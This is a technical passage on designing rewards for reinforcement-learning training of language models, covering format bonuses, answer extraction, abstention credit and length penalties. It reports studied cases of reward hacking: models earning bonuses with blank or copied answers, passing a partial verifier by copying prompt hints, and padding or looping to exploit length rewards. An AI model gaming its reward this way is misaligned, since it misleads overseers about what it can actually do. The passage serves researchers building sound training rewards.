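The training algorithm differentiates the model's probabilities and multiplies the result by a number computed from the reward, which in GRPO is the advantage. It never differentiates the reward itself, so a reward of 0 or 1 can still give a usable gradient, as it does in runs with a plain right-or-wrong verifier. The reward couldn't be differentiable with respect to the text anyway, because text is made of discrete tokens.

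Verma's other point still applies in a different form. The smooth gate gives a larger bonus to a half-right answer backed by a retrieved passage than to a half-right guess, while a hard gate at F1 = 1 treats them the same. This partial credit can help when fully right answers are scarce. A hard threshold can also exaggerate small differences in F1 between answers on either side of it. But if the verifier can only return right or wrong, the smooth gate has only two values, 0 and 0.731, which makes it equivalent to a hard gate with a smaller bonus.

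Partial credit also lets poor answers earn some of the bonus. Suppose all eight answers share one unimportant word with the reference and score F1 = 0.1. The gate is only 0.052, which Verma describes in a table as barely open. If four outputs have good grounding and the other four have none, and they are otherwise alike, GRPO divides by the group's tiny standard deviation and gives them advantages of +1 and −1. GRPO then reinforces grounding at full strength, although every answer is nearly worthless. A hard threshold, such as F1 = 0.5, would give this group no signal.

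The evidence that the gate helped is thin. Verma marks the run without gating as done, gives its result as "survives but worse / declines", and rates the claim as strong, but reports no accuracy figures for that run. Verma concludes that gating improves training quality but isn't needed for survival, which is weaker than the book's claim that reward hacking stops when the terms are gated. The other structural comparisons removed the behavioural terms, removed a method for controlling the model's randomness, or fixed the gate at a constant value. None of them compared the smooth gate with a hard one.

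### Hard conditions and separate normalisation

Liu and colleagues test a hard condition. Their general rule sets an easy reward to 0 unless a harder reward reaches a threshold. In the main experiment, the easy reward was 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, and the harder reward was 1 for a correct answer to a competition mathematics problem.

They first tried changing the weights. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit on AIME, a demanding set of competition problems. The overruns clearly rose only at 0.25. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. The last column of this table is the plain average of the five accuracies they report.

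| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME accuracy | AIME outputs over the limit | Average accuracy on five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, length paid always | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, length paid if right | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, length paid always | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, length paid if right | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

The condition worked as intended early in training. Correctness dipped only slightly and then recovered, whereas previously the models had quickly learned to earn the length reward while losing accuracy. Lowering the weight now also had a steady, predictable effect. Training can therefore work well with a hard gate on a right-or-wrong score.

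The effect on final accuracy is less clear. Under GRPO, conditioning raised accuracy on AIME and lowered it on three other sets, and the average did not change. Under GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, the average rose by 1.4 points. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 4.6-point gain on it is between one and two problems. Liu and colleagues write that conditioning completely removes the problem of the easy reward taking over, but these results don't support so strong a claim. Brevity also conflicts with accuracy more directly than tags do, so conditioning a format bonus could help less.

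A second experiment gives some support to leaving an easy reward ungated. Liu and colleagues trained the same model on programming problems and added 1 to the reward for code that ran without errors, whether or not it passed the tests. The share of programs with errors fell on all four test sets under both algorithms. The average pass rate rose by about 1 point under GRPO and fell by about 1.5 points under GDPO. Baronio and colleagues, however, had seen a similar reward for compiling dominate in their work on graphics kernels. One likely reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed, so many imperfect programs already received partial credit for correctness.

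Separate normalisation doesn't replace the gate, since an unconditional format bonus still teaches layout alone in an all-wrong group.

Verma reports that a per-channel method failed on the search agent. It was also called GDPO, but it was Verma's own variant, which the book expressly separates from the one by Liu and colleagues. It normalised the five rewards within each group before combining them. The four versions, named G1 to G4, ended like this:

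- G1, the basic method, has the label "failed" and no measured result.
- G2, which used rewards for search strategy, was unstable and crashed.
- G3, which gated those rewards, ran out of memory at about step 213.
- G4, which used a budget for the value of each further step, had learned nothing by about step 250.

Verma calls this a clean negative and attributes it to correlation between the rewards. But a crash and a lack of memory are weak evidence against the idea, and G1 can't be assessed without a measurement. The correlation explanation is only partly convincing, because two rewards that rise together reinforce each other when normalised separately. The conflict comes from the penalties, since an agent that searches more may answer better but also incur a larger penalty for tool calls. Separate normalisation can make a small penalty count about as much as correctness, unless the weights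 reduce it again. That fits Verma's diagnosis that the F1 signal in G4 was diluted.

*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) trains another search agent with the version by Liu and colleagues, using a weighted sum of separately normalised rewards. This makes Verma's failures a weak reason to rule the method out for search, though it isn't evidence that the method has an advantage.

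Pavlenko and colleagues go further and apply each reward only to the tokens it concerns. Their models solve a mathematics problem and then state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. An existing method, RLCR, combines the two goals into one reward, *c* − (*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the model is right with probability *p* and reports *q* = *p*, its expected reward is *p*², which is at least the 0 it would earn by refusing to answer and reporting zero confidence.

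The researchers then replaced the squared error with a logarithmic score. The expected reward for an honest attempt becomes *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is negative unless *p* exceeds about 0.65. On harder problems, refusing therefore has a higher expected reward than trying. In training, the model often settled on refusals with extremely low confidence. The same logarithmic score gave solid results when the researchers applied the confidence reward only to the confidence section.

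A designer could route a format bonus in a similar way, applying it only to the tags and not to the reasoning. The bonus could still reinforce the shortcut of closing the think section immediately, because that is itself a choice of tag. The method also needs clear boundaries between sections, which a malformed output may lack.

### Getting past the cold start

Gating the format bonus on correctness hurts most early in a run, when few answers are correct. If one output in twenty is correct, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal. If correct answers must also have think tags to earn any reward, and half of them lack the tags, only one output in forty is rewarded and the share of groups without a signal rises to 82 per cent.

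Verma recognises that the gate almost never opens when nearly every answer scores zero, and recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems before gating the other terms. Xie and colleagues recommend a simpler aid, putting the opening think tag at the end of the prompt so that the base model has one less formatting element to learn.

Two measurements on the untrained model narrow the choice: how often it produces the full layout, and how many groups contain a right answer.

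- If the layout is already reliable and right answers are common, a format requirement is simple and leaves little to exploit. It also suits tasks in which another program will reject malformed output.
- If right answers are common but the layout is patchy, the correctness-gated bonus with a lenient extractor teaches layout without throwing right answers away.
- If the model solves problems but puts the answers where the extractor can't find them, an attempt-contingent bonus can teach the layout.
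- If the problems are simply too hard, a format bonus can't supply the missing skill, and the run needs easier problems or worked examples.

The unconditional bonus has little advantage over the attempt-contingent one, except that it doesn't require defining what counts as an attempt.

A run can also change its format bonus partway through. An attempt-contingent bonus could teach the layout first, and a correctness-gated bonus could then replace it. Verma's advice implies this order, though it isn't a test of switching. The first phase may be short, as it was in the format-only experiment with the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

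Gradually reducing the format bonus has little effect in groups where every answer is wrong. The rewards in such a group differ only by the bonus, so dividing by their standard deviation cancels its size, and cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves the advantages almost unchanged. The small constant that GRPO implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero matters only when the bonus is nearly as small as that constant. A designer who wants a gradual change could instead give the full bonus in a shrinking share of groups, or leave out the division by the standard deviation.

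If the bonus is dropped entirely, the model may stop using the layout. It largely did so in the accuracy-only run of the same experiment, where right answers counted even outside the tags. A correctness-gated bonus still rewards the layout after the switch, as long as the model keeps finding right answers.

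## Deciding what counts as an attempted answer

A bonus given only for attempted answers needs a test for whether the answer tags contain a usable answer. A test that is too loose gives the bonus to blanks and nonsense, and one that is too strict withholds it from real attempts. Either mistake matters most when every response in a group is wrong.

The test only needs to run on wrong answers. If the verifier accepts an answer, the code can count it as an attempt without further checks.

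### Six conditions

The table builds a test for the pencil problem one condition at a time. Each example meets all the conditions above it, so it would earn the bonus if the test had only those conditions. The last row assumes that the prompt shows the layout with a sample answer of 42.

| Condition | Output that it stops |
|---|---|
| The answer slot isn't empty | Nothing between the answer tags |
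| There is exactly one slot | Five pairs of answer tags, containing 61, 62, 63, 64 and 65 |
| A parser can read the content | "84 + ÷" |
| The content is a single answer | "63, 64, 65" |
| The answer is of the right type | "pencil" |
| The answer isn't copied from the prompt's template | "42" |

Reward code can easily mistake an empty answer for an attempted one. It often checks the layout with a pattern such as "opening tag, any characters, closing tag", and in most pattern languages "any characters" can match zero characters. Requiring at least one character doesn't help much, because a single space is enough. The code should trim whitespace from the answer and then check that something is left.

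Checking that the extracted answer isn't empty can also fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an output from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to 99 − 100, which equals −50. The model copied the problem with the wrong signs, then repeatedly wrote an answer box containing only a pair of curly brackets. The extracted answer was "{}", which a check for empty text would accept but a parser that expects a number would reject.

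Cai and colleagues label the output with those boxes as coming from the base model and give no cause for the repetition, so there is little reason to blame a format bonus. They print it because a language model acting as judge accepted it as correct, while their rule-based checker rejected it. Across the 500 problems in the test set, the judge accepted 168 wrong answers and the rule-based checker accepted none. Training on a judge's rewards also gave worse results, with the same model averaging 29.6 per cent over six test sets, compared with 41.1 per cent when trained on the rule-based reward. So it seems unwise to use a language model to decide whether an output is a real attempt when a few lines of code could do it.

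For the second condition, Verma gives a short extractor that returns nothing unless it finds exactly one opening of an answer box. It then follows the brackets until the box closes, and returns nothing if the box never closes or contains only spaces. This would reject the run of empty boxes, but a single box containing "{}" would reach the parser.

Other extractors take the last box, which lets a model correct itself. Accepting an output if any of its slots matches the reference is dangerous, because a model can then make five guesses and get full credit if any one is right. The one-slot rule can wrongly reject outputs, since a model may mention the answer tags while it plans, or box an intermediate result. Searching only the text after the closing think tag avoids most of these errors. The search must also exclude the prompt, or the sample answer in the instructions could count as an attempt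 for every output, including a blank one.

The parser should accept "65.0", "$65" and "65 pencils" as well as "65". The answer's type needs a separate check, because a parser built for algebra may read "pencil" as the product of six variables. Here the answer must be a finished number. For a multiple-choice question it must be one of the listed letters, and for a logic puzzle about several people it must give a verdict on each of them.

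An attempted answer has to be finished because many verifiers compare answers by value. If the question is "What is 17 × 23?", a model can copy "17 × 23" into the answer slot and match the reference without doing any arithmetic. The extractor should check for unfinished expressions before the verifier runs, but still accept a fraction such as 1/2 when that is a proper final answer.

The grading code also has to determine whether a list counts as an attempted answer. "63, 64, 65" is a spread of guesses when the problem has one answer, but an equation may have two solutions. For problems with several answers, the prompt can specify how many to give, and the code can reject longer lists.

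The experimenter who trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on format alone used 42 as the sample answer in the prompt. Banning the sample answer to prevent copying would also penalise a model whose own answer was 42. It is better to change the sample answer to the words "your answer here", because the type check already rejects a copy of them.

Copying from the rest of the prompt is harder to stop, because a correct answer can match a number in the question. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a task in which such copying earns full credit. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the small model Qwen2-0.5B passed the verifier on 99.4 per cent of test prompts but got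 the whole sequence right on 2.2 per cent.

The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples that included this kind of copying, so the result shows how strongly later training can amplify the habit, but not how often a model would discover it on its own. Moya and colleagues also prove that, in general, the verifier's feedback can't reveal the problem. The training record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so someone has to check a sample of them in another way.

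All six conditions apply only to the answer slot. They therefore detect two of the tricks that Xie and colleagues saw on logic puzzles, misplaced reasoning and repeated guesses, but not a skipped or faked think section. A guess of 50 in the pencil problem, made without reasoning, also passes all six, because in the answer slot it looks the same as a wrong answer from a real attempt.

### Strict and lenient extraction

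The code that looks for an attempt doesn't have to be the code that looks for a correct answer. The experimenter with the 0.5-billion-parameter model compared three extractors for the second job, using 500 outputs on school-level arithmetic problems:

- The lenient extractor gave credit if the correct number appeared anywhere in the output.
- The last-number extractor read the final number in the text.
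- The strict extractor read only what was between the answer tags.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, identified the answer each output gave. In a separate check on 50 outputs, its readings matched the experimenter's on 48, and the experimenter attributed the other two to errors in the hand labels. Based on the model's readings, 140 of the 500 outputs were correct. F1 in this table combines the share of credited outputs that were correct with the share of correct outputs that were credited.

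| Extractor | Right outputs credited, of 140 | Wrong outputs credited, of 360 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 135 | 57 | 0.813 |
| Last number | 128 | 5 | 0.938 |
| Strict | 44 | 2 | 0.473 |

The strict extractor almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it missed more than two thirds of the right ones, mostly because the untrained model left out the tags. The model would leave them out less often as it learned the layout. The last-number extractor did best, failing mainly when another number followed the answer.

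Verma argues for the opposite choice. In Verma's recipe, the prompt specifies one place for the answer, the extractor does not guess when that place is missing or malformed, and a mathematics library compares the values so that 1/2 matches 0.5. The argument draws on a mistake in one of Verma's own evaluations, where the model used up its limit of 512 tokens on reasoning before it reached the answer box. A fallback rule then picked up a number from the middle of the working, which made the model look broken. When Verma raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, turned off the thinking mode and accepted only boxed answers, the trained model scored 90.5 per cent and the untrained one 89.5 per cent, a difference that Verma attributes to noise.

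That evaluation changed three settings at once, so it doesn't show how much the extractor contributed. The longer limit and the shorter reasoning may account for most of the difference. A random number in a box is in the agreed format, so Verma's claim that a reward which demands that format can't be gamed by "answer-shaped noise" is too strong.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if finding correct answers and detecting attempts are treated as separate jobs. A number taken from the middle of the working seldom happens to equal the reference, so the last-number rule gave credit to only five wrong outputs. But it would be useless for detecting attempts. Verma notes that such a rule finds an answer in nearly every output, so nearly every output would count as an attempt under an attempt-contingent bonus. A reasonable design can therefore use a lenient rule to find correct answers and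 still require a clean answer slot before giving the bonus.

Lenient reading during training risks teaching a model to mention many numbers. The experimenter's run with the lenient reward shows no clear sign of this, but it lasted only 100 steps. At the start of the run, about a third of the credited outputs didn't end on the right number, and the share was about the same at the end.

The same experimenter then trained one copy of the model with each extractor as the reward. The second column below gives accuracy measured with the judge under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. The third gives accuracy measured with the last-number rule when the model samples its tokens at random, as it does in training.

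| Extractor used as the reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Lenient | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Strict | 0.480 | 0.282 |

Under greedy decoding, the most faithful extractor gave the worst results when used as the reward. This is surprising, but the evidence is weak. Each run used one random seed, and the gap between 0.320 and 0.460 is seven of the 50 test problems. That is about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent, so chance could easily produce it. The ranking also changes under sampling, where the strict reward comes last.

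The experimenter read the failed outputs and found that they still contained step-by-step working, with ordinary arithmetic mistakes, so the model doesn't seem to have exploited the last-number rule. The experimenter suggests that training on random samples improved the model's typical output without protecting its most probable one. Extracting answers accurately doesn't guarantee a good reward, but this result is no reason to prefer a less accurate extractor.

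### What strictness costs a weak model

A strict extractor does the most harm when the model can solve problems but hasn't learned the layout. In the comparison above, the strict rule credited 46 of the 500 outputs and the last-number rule credited 133. If all the problems were equally hard, about 46 per cent of groups of eight would contain no credited output under the strict rule, against 8 per cent under the last-number rule. The model would then learn nothing from nearly half of the strict run's computation at first. This may be why the strict run gained so little under sampling, though one seed isn't enough to be sure.

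As with the format requirement, GRPO can make correct answers less likely if they earn no credit. Cai and colleagues simulated something close to this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Their artificial verifier rejected 45 per cent of correct answers in risky formats, such as decimals or answers outside the box, and 5 per cent of those in standard formats. It also accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers. Training on this reward lowered average accuracy over six test sets from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, whereas training on an ordinary rule-based reward raised it to 31.6 per cent. The simulation included both kinds of error, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from rejecting correct answers.

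Strict extraction can also distort an evaluation. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of tasks, with reward models judging the outputs. The GSM8K prompts asked for four hash signs before the answer, while those for another set of mathematics problems asked for it in a box. Three of the trained models put every answer in a box and scored 0.00 on GSM8K, where the untrained model had scored 32.0 per cent. On the set that asked for boxes, their scores rose from 19.8 per cent to between 35.8 and 72.6 per cent.

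Feng and colleagues call this format hacking, but a score of zero here mostly reflects where the models put their answers and is no evidence that they forgot how to do arithmetic. Training with the reward models had apparently never taught them to respond to the difference between the two prompts. A run rewarded by numeric matching scored 95.3 per cent on GSM8K, which suggests that strict grading during training can teach a model to use a layout it is able to produce. An evaluation should report both strict and lenient scores, so that a change in layout isn't mistaken for a change in ability.

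A designer can estimate how many right answers a strict extractor wrongly rejects without rereading every output. Cai and colleagues send a random tenth of the rejected outputs to a second verifier, a small language model, and multiply the number it overturns by ten. Suppose the extractor accepts 300 outputs and rejects 700. If the second verifier overturns 14 of the 70 it checks, the extractor wrongly rejected about 140 right answers, or 32 per cent of an estimated 440.

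This works better for estimating the rate of missed answers than for deciding which answers to reward. When Cai and colleagues rewarded the overturned answers, average accuracy was lower than with the strict rule alone for three of the four models they tested. When they instead used the estimated rate to correct the training updates, all four models did better than with the strict rule. The correction has to bypass GRPO's usual normalisation, which would cancel it.

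### Guessing and "I don't know"

The type check also requires a decision about how to treat outputs such as "I don't know", which isn't a number and so wouldn't earn the bonus under the test above.

When a model can't answer a four-option question at all, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time and always earns the bonus, so it averages 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, while "I don't know" earns 0. Most of that gap comes from the verifier's credit for lucky guesses. On a problem like the pencil one, where a blind guess might be right one time in a hundred, guessing averages 0.11, and nearly all of that comes from the bonus. Xie and colleagues' scoring also favors guessing over "I don't know", since it ranks a missing answer below a wrong one.

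A designer who wants honest abstentions can pay for them. If a right answer earns 1 + *b*, a wrong attempt earns *b*, and an abstention earns *s*, then answering has the higher average reward when the chance of being right, *p*, satisfies

*p* > *s* − *b*

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and any attempt earns a bonus of *b* = 0.1, a blind guess among four options averages 0.35, so an abstention must earn more than that to beat it. A penalty for wrong answers can also remove the incentive to guess. Without the bonus, if a wrong answer earns −1/3 and an abstention 0, a blind guess averages 0. Adding the bonus raises that average to 0.1, and the penalty must rise to about 0.47 to bring it back to 0.

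These thresholds are based on average rewards, but GRPO's normalisation can override them. The next table shows the advantage of an abstention in a group with two abstentions and six attempts, all of which earn the 0.1 bonus.

| Reward for abstaining | All six attempts wrong | One attempt right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.2 | +1.73 | −0.15 |
| 0.6 | +1.73 | +0.71 |

When every attempt is wrong, an abstention worth 0.2 gets the same strong push as one worth 0.6.

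This can teach a model to give up on problems it should attempt. Suppose attempts are right 15 per cent of the time, an attempt earns 0.25 on average, and an abstention earns 0.2. Attempting is better, but over many groups like those in the table, the average advantage of an abstention is about +0.49, because the groups in which every attempt fails outweigh the rest. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average is about −0.04, which discourages abstaining, as the designer intended.

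Refusals came to dominate in Pavlenko and colleagues' experiments with a logarithmic confidence score, although in that setup refusing hard problems earned a higher average reward than attempting them. Credit for abstaining is therefore risky at a cold start, when every answer in most groups is wrong. It is safer to add it later, once the model solves a fair share of the problems.

A more modest option is to count a clearly stated "I don't know" as an attempt and give it the same 0.1 reward as a wrong answer. In a group with no correct answers, a guess and an abstention with the same layout get the same reward, so GRPO favors neither. The verifier still rewards lucky guesses, but the format bonus no longer adds to the incentive to guess.

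## Setting length terms without rewarding padding

The pencil problem takes a few lines to solve, but a model in training may write pages about it. Extra text is worth generating only if it makes a right answer more likely, and a reward that increases with length reinforces padding as well as useful working. Outputs can also grow longer when the reward doesn't depend on length, because of how the training algorithm spreads each output's advantage over its tokens.

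### How a long wrong answer escapes most of its penalty

GRPO averages the training loss over the tokens of each output, then averages over the outputs in the group. Within a group, each token therefore has this weight in the update:

weight per token = advantage ÷ number of tokens in the output

An output's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the weight applied to each token is also the weight on the whole output. In the first pencil example, where three of eight answers are right, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.77 and a right one has +1.29. The last column below divides by a constant (here 1,000) instead of the output's length.

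| Output | Weight under GRPO | Weight with a constant divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0077 | −0.00077 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.00077 | −0.00077 |
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0129 | +0.00129 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.00129 | +0.00129 |

When the loss is averaged over the tokens in each response, lengthening a wrong answer tenfold cuts the penalty on each token by 90 per cent, whether the added text is real working or repeated text from a loop. Among right answers, the averaging favours shorter ones.

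Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed the constant divisor. Their method, Dr. GRPO, uses this divisor and also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, so the reward didn't depend on length. Under GRPO, outputs kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, output length levelled off, and wrong answers on the test sets were much shorter. The comparison changes both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the constant divisor.

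Other evidence leaves the size of the bias uncertain. In *RL in Name Only* (2025), a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong answers than from right ones alone, which fits the explanation. *R²PO* (2026) measured a small effect after 100 steps of GRPO, with wrong answers growing from 281 to 295 tokens while right ones stayed at 212. That test used only 100 arithmetic problems, so a few unusual outputs could account for the difference. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because the opposing effects of right and wrong answers roughly balance within a step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole outputs instead of single tokens, where clipping leaves mostly right answers in each update and outputs shrink.

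The averaging also worsens the effect of an unconditional format bonus. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong. Four are blank answers of 20 tokens that earn the bonus, and four are attempts of 1,000 tokens that miss it because they omit a tag. Their advantages are +1 and −1, but after averaging, the weights per token are +0.05 and −0.001. GRPO therefore pushes towards each token of a blank answer fifty times as hard as it pushes away from each token of an attempt.

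This is worth fixing before adding any length term, and the fix is easy. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token also gets the same divisor. The researchers had noticed that very long outputs were often gibberish or repetition, and that averaging within each output barely penalised them. The change raised the AIME score by only one point, from 41 to 42 per cent, but they report steadier training and healthier growth in length. Switching to PPO doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same averaging in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's own formula doesn't include it.

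### A reward that pays for longer wrong answers

Some designers want longer outputs, at least on problems the model can't yet solve. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to encourage longer outputs while keeping length under control. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long worked solutions from a stronger model, then trained them with PPO on competition mathematics. Each output could be up to 14,336 tokens long.

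With a plain reward of 1 for a right answer, both models wrote longer and longer outputs until many hit the length limit. Accuracy then fell, at one point to almost zero. Because an unfinished output earns nothing, the limit itself restrained length somewhat. The share of outputs that overran it levelled off below 100 per cent, but training was still unstable.

Their replacement, the cosine reward, follows three ordering rules:

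1. A right answer earns more than a wrong one.
2. A short right answer earns more than a long right one.
3. A short wrong answer loses more than a long wrong one.

The third rule is meant to make the model think for longer when it is unlikely to be right. For an output of length *L*, with a limit of *L*_max, the reward is

*r*_L + ½ (*r*₀ − *r*_L) × (1 + cos(π*L* / *L*_max))

where *r*₀ is the value at length zero and *r*_L the value at the limit. (The formula in the paper's appendix swaps these two values, so this version follows the paper's definitions instead.) In the main runs, a right answer fell from +2 to +1 as it got longer, a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0, and any output that reached the limit earned −10.

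| Length in tokens | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | +2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | +1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | +1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | +1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 14,336 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 | −10.00 | −10.00 |

These values satisfy all three rules but still strongly reward padding. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens earns −9.88. Padding it to 13,000 tokens raises that to −0.21, a gain of 9.67 points. Solving the problem in 1,000 tokens would have gained 11.87 points. Padding alone therefore gives about four fifths of the gain from solving the problem.

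The relative size of the rewards also affects when the model should stop. Near length zero, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*). This is better than writing almost to the limit and being wrong, which earns about 0, only if *p* is above 83 per cent. The threshold falls to about 63 per cent when right answers are worth about 6, and to 50 per cent when they are worth about 10. Yeo and colleagues tried both of these settings and found that outputs became longer as the reward for right answers got lower, which they describe as a kind of trained risk aversion. In another run, the reward for right answers rose with length, from 0 up to 10. Length increased sharply, and test scores suffered because the model became worse at finishing within the limit.

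The cosine reward made length and training accuracy much more stable than they were under the plain reward, and it improved test scores. But after enough training, the model began to lengthen its outputs on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer different approaches. They found that the upward pressure on length and the repetition were worse when training accuracy was low, as the table predicts, because only wrong answers gain from length.

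The same reward could be even worse in GRPO. If seven wrong answers in a group have the same length and an eighth loops almost to the limit, the looping answer gets as large an advantage as a single right answer would. GRPO's averaging would at least limit the effect by spreading that advantage over the answer's many tokens, but the constant divisor that fixes the first problem removes this unintended limit.

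### Charging repetition to the tokens that repeat

Yeo and colleagues added a penalty of −0.05 for every token in a 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the output. Test scores improved and outputs got shorter. They report, without giving scores for the comparison, that penalizing the repeated tokens worked better than applying a single penalty to the whole output, presumably because the model could learn where the repetition was.

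PPO can assign a reward to a particular token, and a discount factor γ determines how far back that reward or penalty extends. For each repeated token, a token *d* places earlier receives a penalty of 0.05 × γ^*d*. Suppose an output goes wrong and loops for its last 8,000 tokens. The table shows the total penalty for two of its tokens, before PPO subtracts the expected reward.

| Discount factor | First token of the loop | Token 2,000 places earlier |
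|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | −400 |
| 0.999 | −50 | −6.8 |
| 0.99 | −5 | 0.0 |

Without discounting, the repetition penalty falls as heavily on a sensible first step as on the token that started the loop, and it is far larger than the correctness reward, which ranges from −10 to +2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty falls mainly on tokens near the repetition.

The correctness reward needs a higher discount factor because it arrives at the end of the response. With a factor of 0.99, a token 2,000 places earlier would get almost none of it. Yeo and colleagues therefore changed PPO to give each kind of reward its own discount factor. These are their test scores, in per cent. TheoremQA tests the use of theorems in mathematics, science and finance, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

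| Correctness discount | Repetition discount | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

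The evidence strongly supports leaving the correctness reward undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model ended up worse on every test than before training, and it constantly switched approaches, dropping any that didn't lead to an answer at once. Support for discounting the repetition penalty heavily is much weaker. A factor of 0.999 did best on three of the four tests, but 0.99, which most of the paper's other runs used, beat no discounting only on MATH-500.

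Ordinary GRPO can't use this method directly because it gives every token in an output the same advantage. So a repetition penalty applies to the good steps as well as the loop, unless the designer adds a separate term for individual tokens.

### Penalising only the overrun

The opposite approach is to discourage long outputs. *DAPO* adds a term called soft overlong punishment, which leaves most lengths alone and takes effect only near the limit:

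- 0, if *L* ≤ *L*_max − *L*_cache
- ((*L*_max − *L*_cache) − *L*) / *L*_cache, if *L* is between that point and *L*_max
- −1, if *L* > *L*_max

The researchers set *L*_max to 20,480 tokens and *L*_cache to 4,096. An output of up to 16,384 tokens loses nothing, one of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5, and one at the limit loses 1. They wanted a gradual slope because a flat penalty for truncated outputs can punish sound reasoning just for being long. (Another option is to leave truncated outputs out of the update.)

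This term depends on the rest of *DAPO*'s design in two ways. First, *DAPO* gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a right answer at the limit totals 0 and still beats a short wrong one. The running example uses a 0-or-1 reward, so a right answer with full layout at the limit would earn 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, the same as a short blank answer with all its tags. A designer using such a reward should choose a smaller penalty. Second, *DAPO* discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples new ones. Without that filter, GRPO would magnify the length penalty in all-wrong groups, as it magnifies a format bonus.

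Adding soft overlong punishment raised *DAPO*'s accuracy on AIME from 38 to 41 per cent, a gain of about one problem out of 30. The researchers added their techniques one after another, so the gain might differ in another order. *VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The punishment produced the shortest outputs of the methods tested and limited both exploration and performance.

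### Two length rewards for one medical model

In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) used both kinds of term while training a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO on multiple-choice medical questions. They began with soft overlong punishment. Mean length fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245, then rose to about 465 by the end of the run. They considered 465 tokens reasonable for a multiple-choice question, but some answers were poorly written and contained what looked like hallucinations. They tried ratios of 4:1 and 2:1 between the maximum length and the point where the penalty begins, and got almost the same lengths from both.

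The size of the drop is surprising, because the penalty is zero below its threshold and gives the model no direct reason to keep shortening its outputs. This may be partly because output lengths vary a lot, so a model reliably avoids the penalty only if its average length is well below the threshold. The task probably contributed too. Adly and colleagues note that the model could often reach the correct answer letter through illogical reasoning, so the correctness reward did little to preserve the written reasoning.

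They then switched to a composite reward with terms for accuracy, format, length (a cosine reward) and repetition. The repetition term counted repeated three-word sequences and penalized the output as a whole. Output length now rose gradually, but around step 526 the model began wrapping nearly every word in double asterisks, adding meaningless phrases and contradicting itself. It recovered as training continued.

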